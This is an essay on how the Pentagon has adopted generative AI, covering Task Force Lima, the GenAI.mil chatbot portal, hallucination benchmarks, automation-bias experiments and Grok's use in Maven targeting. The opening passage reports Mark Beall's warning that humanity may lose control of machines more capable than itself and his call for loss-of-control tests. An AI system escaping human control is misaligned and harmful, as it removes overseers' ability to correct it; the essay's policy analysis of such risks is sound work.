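Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, put the opposing case in his speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025). He thought that the United States might have only three years to prepare. He distinguished the race with China for economic and military power from humanity's race to keep control of machines more capable than itself, and warned that trying to win the first could mean losing the second. He wanted tighter export controls, faster military adoption of AI, much more research on making AI do what people intend, classified tests for loss of control, and a treaty with China. He also wanted the government to have plans for nationalising AI development if it threatened the constitutional order.

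Beall relied heavily on the fears of the people building AI, which are weak evidence that AGI is as close as three years away. But his case for preparing doesn't depend on that date. Treaties, secure facilities and emergency plans take years, and if AGI would make events move as fast as he expects, the Pentagon can't put off preparing until it has a finished system to test. Martell's method of measuring a tool on a task has little to offer here because there is no tool to measure yet, but it does protect the military from spending heavily on predictions nobody can check.

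Congress has since told the Pentagon to do some of this planning. Section 1535 of the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, required an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 and a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must study when AGI might arrive and how far rivals have progressed towards it, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a list by ARI, an advocacy group that supported the measure. Section 1533 of the same act addressed Martell's concern by ordering a team to set performance standards and testing procedures for the AI models that the department develops or buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization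 Act*.

In June 2026 a North Carolina congressman proposed going further. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would give Martell's old office an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" and have it assess the case for a secure, Pentagon-led project to build AGI. Martell had told the Dallas audience that he disliked comparisons between AI and the secret Manhattan Project, and preferred to compare it to the Apollo programme, which paid for his mother's mathematics degree. The amendment would also require the office to define tiers of AGI by what a system can do in areas such as cyberattack, deception and weapons research, which would give testers specific abilities to measure.

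## What the Pentagon did, and what research found

Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima on 10 August 2023, the day before Martell's DEF CON talk. In her memo to senior leaders, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023), she noted that LLMs write with a detail and "apparent coherence" that used to require a human author. According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *DoD Unveils Generative AI/LLM Task Force* (2023), she told the group to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" the technology across the department.

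Three days before the memo, Martell told the television interviewer Christiane Amanpour that it was "incumbent upon us" to set out use cases and acceptability conditions. Task Force Lima quoted him in its briefing slides to explain why the Pentagon needed the task force, so it is fair to ask whether the Pentagon ever produced those use cases and conditions.

### From error limits to a toolkit

The task force's first product was interim guidance, which the department kept internal. According to a spokesperson cited in DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*, it banned no tools outright. Each part of the department had to write down the risks of each use, decide which were acceptable and justify the decision. Staff could not enter classified or controlled information into public chatbots. They were accountable for whatever they did with a tool's help,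 and the guidance advised them to "verify and cross-check all outputs".

Like Martell's advice in Baltimore, this left the checking to users who might not know enough to do it. Two units could also set different limits for the same task.

Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the task force, collected ideas from across the military. He had about 180 by late 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*, and more than 200 by March 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024). Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024) reported that Lugo estimated 60 percent were for a chatbot.

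Most of this was office work. One project would answer questions about personnel rules from the military's own publications. Bill Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, thought filling in forms and summarising documents were the most promising uses. He also favoured intelligence analysis, because analysts already double-check unreliable material. But Hicks's examples included faster assessments of battle damage, which can help a commander decide whether to strike a target again.

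Lugo planned to turn Martell's acceptability conditions into a procedure. For a task such as summarising, the task force would set a required score and then look for a model that reached it. He compared the requirement to road conditions and the model to a self-driving car that can handle some roads but not others. Streilein promised a first version for the end of June 2024, with test data and five levels for how far an LLM ensures accuracy on its own. Martell told Congress that people were claiming level five when the technology was at level three, with a few at level four.

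The plan depended on scoring each task separately, because a single level would be misleading for an LLM that summarises well but gives bad wiring instructions. CDAO's *AI for Decision Advantage* slides start from the use case and list a company that had already converted benchmark scores into levels.

The task force closed in December 2024. Its final summary, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), cites hallucinations and "limited test and evaluation techniques" as reasons for caution. It recommends placing testers inside pilot projects and telling users in plain language what the tools can't do, but doesn't mention the maturity model or acceptability criteria. Radha Plumb, Martell's successor, said the group had made enough progress to move on to "actual execution". She set up an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with $100 million for early projects, according to Federal News Network's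 *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*.

The office also published a toolkit that month. It contains a guide to help people decide whether generative AI suits their need, and 33 additional tools for the technology's particular risks, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). Martell proposed asking that question before starting. He also proposed setting a maximum error rate, but none of these documents gives one for any task.

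The gap seems to have lasted. The department lacks standardised, comprehensive benchmarks for AI safety, according to *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. Congress also ordered performance standards in December 2025, which suggests that good ones did not yet exist.

### A chatbot on every desktop

In August 2025 the CDAO stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under the research and engineering office, headed by Emil Michael. According to *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025), the CDAO had also lost many senior leaders and technical staff during the Trump administration's workforce cuts, and Michael was holding weekly "recruiting Tuesdays" to replace them. Some analysts feared that the move would bury AI in the bureaucracy. Andrew Mapes,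 then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let staff work much faster.

On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave military personnel, civilians and contractors access to a version of Google's Gemini. Google suggested it for unclassified work such as onboarding staff and speeding up contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", according to Lopez's *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025). Some employees at first suspected that the pop-up inviting them to use the site was a cybersecurity test.

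The tool displays a notice reminding users to double-check everything it produces, which repeats the 2023 advice. The notice is similar to the ChatGPT disclaimer that Martell had described in Baltimore.

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 gave the CDAO seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil. In the memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he listed testing and certification rules as possible obstacles to rapid deployment. He ordered the creation of a board that could waive requirements not imposed by law, and he wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

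Thirty days is enough time for a lot of testing, but proving 99.999% accuracy in that time would take about 150 experts working full-time to check the roughly 300,000 answers needed. The Pentagon could staff that for one critical use, but hardly for every use of every new model.

ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The Pentagon announced the addition of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Security testing mostly concerns whether outsiders can steal data or manipulate the system, so a chatbot that passes can still give wrong answers.

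James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil. About half a million used generative AI nearly every day, compared with roughly 80,000 users in total when the second Trump administration began, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure. If only 1.7 million people had ever used the site, 2 million can't have used it in a week, so either the officials were counting different things or one number was out of date.

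If half a million people each ask one question a day, a 1 percent error rate would produce 5,000 wrong answers daily. The officials in these reports gave figures for users and for the 100,000 AI agents that staff had built, but no error rate or audit results. The reports therefore don't show how often the tools mislead people, or whether anyone at the Pentagon knows.

In June 2026, Pentagon officials boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. This fits Martell's idea of a good use if the official responsible edits the draft as if his career depended on it. The headline's advice to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can" sets a lower standard.

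Cameron Stanley, who now has Martell's old job, is also scared, but mainly of a shortage of computing power. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," he said at the September conference. He wanted models that were "fit for purpose", which sounds like Martell, but his reason was to reduce the cost of running them.

In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, to comply with a presidential order that agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The office's website now names only its two top officials. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople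 would not confirm who runs Maven. This makes it harder for outsiders to know who is accountable when a system fails.

### The case for moving fast

There is a good argument that the Pentagon was right not to wait for better error measurements. Michael pointed out that the military collects a lot of satellite intelligence that nobody analyses. An analyst who would otherwise see nothing may be better off with an imperfect summary, as long as he treats it as a lead to follow up.

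In its final summary, Task Force Lima recommended expanding the military's own chatbots because staff without a secure tool may type sensitive information into a public one. A ban might not have stopped people from using LLMs, and it would have made their use harder to supervise.

Michael Perry, an Air Force officer, argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that LLMs can help military planners by summarising orders, suggesting unusual plans and arguing against a favoured one. He notes that many commanders prefer an 80 percent solution now to a perfect one too late. But no model he compared was perfect, and he would treat an LLM like a junior lieutenant, who earns trust through measured performance. This is compatible with Martell's position, since both men would let experts use a fallible assistant whose weaknesses they know.

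Officials also cite the danger of falling behind. Stanley called a slowdown in AI development "unilateral disarmament", as Graham reported, and Hegseth told staff that mastering the tool would let them outpace adversaries. Skills and computing capacity take years to build, so starting late could do lasting damage. That is a reason to train people and run trials early, but a much weaker reason to skip measurement, because acting first on a wrong answer doesn't help an army.

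All these arguments rely on a human to catch the errors. How well that works depends on how many errors there are and whether people notice them.

### How often models are wrong

Published hallucination rates range from under 1 percent to over 70 percent, mostly because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's SimpleQA asks 4,326 short factual questions, and a model may decline to answer. In its article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on this test. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined. It got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined the other 52 percent.

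The newer model answered no more questions correctly than the older one, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time. OpenAI says developers end up with models that guess because most tests reward a correct guess and give nothing for declining. This explanation adds to Martell's complaint that developers had aimed for fluency, and it suggests penalising wrong answers more than missing ones.

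AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 harder questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models may decline to answer here too. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, scored 88 percent. It got a little over half of all questions right, so it was wrong on about 41 percent of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, cut the rate to about 50 percent with similar accuracy, so it was wrong on a little over 20 percent of the total.

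Hallucination rates are much lower when the model is given the facts. The software company Vectara has models summarise a document and measures the share of summaries that contain unsupported claims. In spring 2025 the lowest rate was 0.7 percent. When Vectara switched to longer and harder documents that November, several leading models exceeded 10 percent.

Even Vectara's 0.7 percent is 700 times the error rate that five nines allows. But none of these figures measures how often GenAI.mil gives a soldier or clerk a wrong answer. SimpleQA uses questions chosen because earlier models had gotten them wrong, and models must answer without looking anything up. Everyday questions are often easier, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, but a question about new or secret equipment may be harder than anything in a public test. The only way to learn the error rate in actual use is to have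 experts check the answers to a random sample of real questions, which the Pentagon could do with its own system's records.

### Whether people notice

Martell's argument also depends on people believing fluent answers that are wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues tested something close to this by showing people an LLM's answers with its explanations and asking how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the answers' accuracy when they read the model's usual explanations.

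The researchers then varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answers, although they didn't make the answers more accurate. Wording that expressed doubt made people less confident, and when the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, people were better at judging the answers. The experiment can't show how much fluency matters by itself, because all the explanations were fluent.

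*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 558 people looked at briefly displayed images, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgement in well over half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

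The participants weren't soldiers and nobody was at risk, so trained crews might do better. The task was also deliberately hard, and it is sensible to reconsider a shaky judgement when an adviser disagrees. But the result is bad news for human review, because these people gave up opinions they had already formed on their own. They trusted the most human-like robot only modestly more than the least human-like one. Martell was probably right about overtrust, but fluency may be a smaller part of the cause than he thought.

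Training may help, but a little may not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from an AI or a human. People with a little knowledge of AI were most prone to rely too much on AI, while those with the most knowledge were more careful. In under a year, GenAI.mil has given more than a million people a little experience with AI.

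### Targeting and weapons

In 2023 Martell ruled out LLMs for "anything kinetic". Court filings in June 2026 revealed that the military had used a version of Grok inside Maven during the war with Iran. According to Stanley, the system supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, though many people would have worked in parallel. It is not clear what Grok contributed. Summarising reports is less dangerous than proposing a target, but at that pace a reviewer may have little time to notice a mistake in either.

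The Pentagon has much stricter rules for weapons than for office software. Its directive on autonomous weapons, updated in January 2023, requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But an LLM that summarises intelligence for a targeting officer is not a weapon, so it probably falls outside the directive, even though its errors could lead to a mistaken strike.

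Brigadier General Reid Novotny, chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, thinks existing rules are enough. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he said his command knows in advance to avoid hospitals and schools, tests whether a model does what it should, and would never release a tool without human control. The procedure is sound, but he didn't say how low a model's error rate must be to pass.

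Anthropic also cited reliability, among other reasons, in its dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's leading models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. He objected to the mass surveillance of Americans on civil liberties grounds. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Amodei's condition is narrower than Martell's because it would still allow an LLM to help a human choose targets.
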